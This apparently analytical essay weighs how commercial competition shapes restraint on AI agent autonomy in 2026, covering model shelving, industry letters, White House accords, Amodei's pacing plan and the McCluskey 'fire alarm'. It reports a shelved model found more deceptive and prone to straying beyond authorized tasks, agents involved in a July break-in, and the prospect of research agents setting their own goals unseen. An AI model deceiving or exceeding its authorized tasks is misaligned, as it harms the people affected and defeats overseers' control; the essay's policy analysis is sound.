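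Dots can start tasks without a request and can now sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. But Ortiz reported that purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature still need the user's approval. OpenAI has kept a person in charge of at least one consequential kind of action, which is the division of labour that premise 5 requires. However, the approval step is a setting that OpenAI could change. If a competitor let its agent make small purchases without approval and customers liked it, OpenAI would gain by doing the same, while much of the cost of any fraud might fall on shops and banks.

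### A shelved model and missing data

Companies also held back in 2026, sometimes to their own disadvantage. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI launched Dots, news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

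That last fault concerns autonomy directly, because a system that strays from its task is no longer bounded. OpenAI gave up at least some weeks of sales to avoid releasing such a system, so h must have seemed larger than g in this case. But nobody had asked for this autonomy, and it would also have annoyed customers. The company continued to sell authorized autonomy. Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

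Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. He may have expected shareholders to increase the pressure. But private investors would also want a return, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time.

The Chinese company Moonshot offers a rare case where the loss of capability from restraint was measured. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain (9.5 of 57.5 points).

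The sacrifice doesn't seem to have hurt the model much in the market. By 3 December, it led all models with published weights on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For a capability that few customers pay for, g was apparently small, and a company facing fierce competition could leave some of it out without falling far behind. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot had also limited what the model knew but not how freely it could act, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it as an agent.

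### Rules for everyone

A company that would fall too far behind by holding back alone may still want a rule that makes its rivals hold back too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By late September, Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatories above 1,300. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

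*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Coming from the head of a leading company, this is close to an admission that g exceeds h. Karpf agreed about the race but objected that Amodei's company was winning it and that the industry should not write its own rules.

The White House preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model going faster still benefits each company as much as before. Open Magazine's *Super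 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering giving the accord legal force.

A draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days to review powerful new models. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, industry objections, including some from Sacks, delayed the order, and the signed version cut the review period to 30 days.

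*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a more detailed plan in November. The plan would legally require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait of this kind on itself.

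Anthropic waits two weeks when it acts alone, and its chief executive proposes waiting four to six times as long if everyone has to wait. The difference gives a rough idea of how competition affects restraint. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as wanting to try a short delay first, but it is what one would expect if the company fell further behind its competitors with each extra day it waited alone.

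Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. His objection is reasonable for assessments and resident evaluators, which a large company can pay for more easily than a small one. It is weaker for the waiting period, because that applies to companies whose models can already speed up research, and it would give others time to catch up. The objection also doesn't answer Amodei's point about the race, because a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be the only way to stop everyone from cutting corners.

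Foreign competitors are a harder problem for the plan. In AISI's July comparison, two leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. A single wait of two to three months could use up a quarter to three-quarters of that lead, unless Chinese developers also waited.

California acted on h. On 16 November, it sued OpenAI over the July break-in by the company's agents, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Basu describes a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier, which may help the state's case. If California wins, every developer will have to expect to pay for more of the harm its agents do. Joy wanted compulsory insurance for the same purpose, and liability has the same weakness against a catastrophe.

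Britain has proposed the broadest principle. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

These measures differ a good deal in whether they affect autonomy at all:

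| Measure | Does it limit autonomy? | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Only the unauthorized kind | Delays one model | A later model is on sale |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack data | No | Weakens one capability | Done |
| American executive order | No | Gives officials 30 days to check a model | Signed |
| White House accord | No | Adds audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
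| *Pacing the Frontier* | Possibly, in AI research | Seeks tools to slow automated development | Request to government |
| Amodei's plan | Partly, in AI research | Slows and checks the strongest models | Proposal |
| California's lawsuit | Indirectly | Makes harm more expensive for developers | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | Yes, in principle | Would keep people in control | Proposal |

Most of the effort has gone into checking how capable a model is or delaying its release. A company could pass every audit, wait 90 days and then sell an agent that runs a customer's business without supervision. The compact might rule that out, but it has no agreed text, and "control" could mean anything from approving each payment to being able to switch the system off.

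### McCluskey's warning sign

McCluskey suggested in 2019 that the line between narrow and broad goals could work as a fire alarm. If developers had to switch to broad goals to compete, that would be a clear sign that the risks were high and that something was wrong with Drexler's picture. He already had trouble deciding which side of the line the voice assistants Siri and Alexa fell on. Their designers had some incentive to give them goals extending well into the future, to help them adapt better to each customer. He could imagine the result being either a set of bounded services or something that acted much more like an agent.

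Dots and Muse are the successors of those assistants, and some of the conditions for alarm have now been met. A standing instruction to look after somebody's affairs has no natural end, unlike a request to book a flight. Companies are adding this persistence while competing openly for the same customers, and none of the developers that signed the White House accord has offered to give up agents. Premise 6 has therefore already failed for strict tools.

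The more serious part, the pursuit of open-ended goals, has not clearly appeared. Users still set an assistant's broad job, which consists mostly of small tasks, and they can end it. No leading company has announced a product trained to maximize some result in the world without limit, or said that it needs one to keep up. Customers may not want one either, because a household assistant that acquired money and influence for its own purposes would be a bad assistant. g may well be negative for such goals, as it was for replicators.

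This could change first in AI research. A company's own research agents work out of sight of customers and rivals, and a small advantage in one generation of models may carry over to the next. The work of improving models also never ends. Anthropic has a use for a 14-day wait only because its models already help build their successors. If one company let such agents choose their own research goals and allocate their own computing power, its competitors would have a strong reason to follow, and McCluskey's alarm might be triggered without anyone outside knowing.
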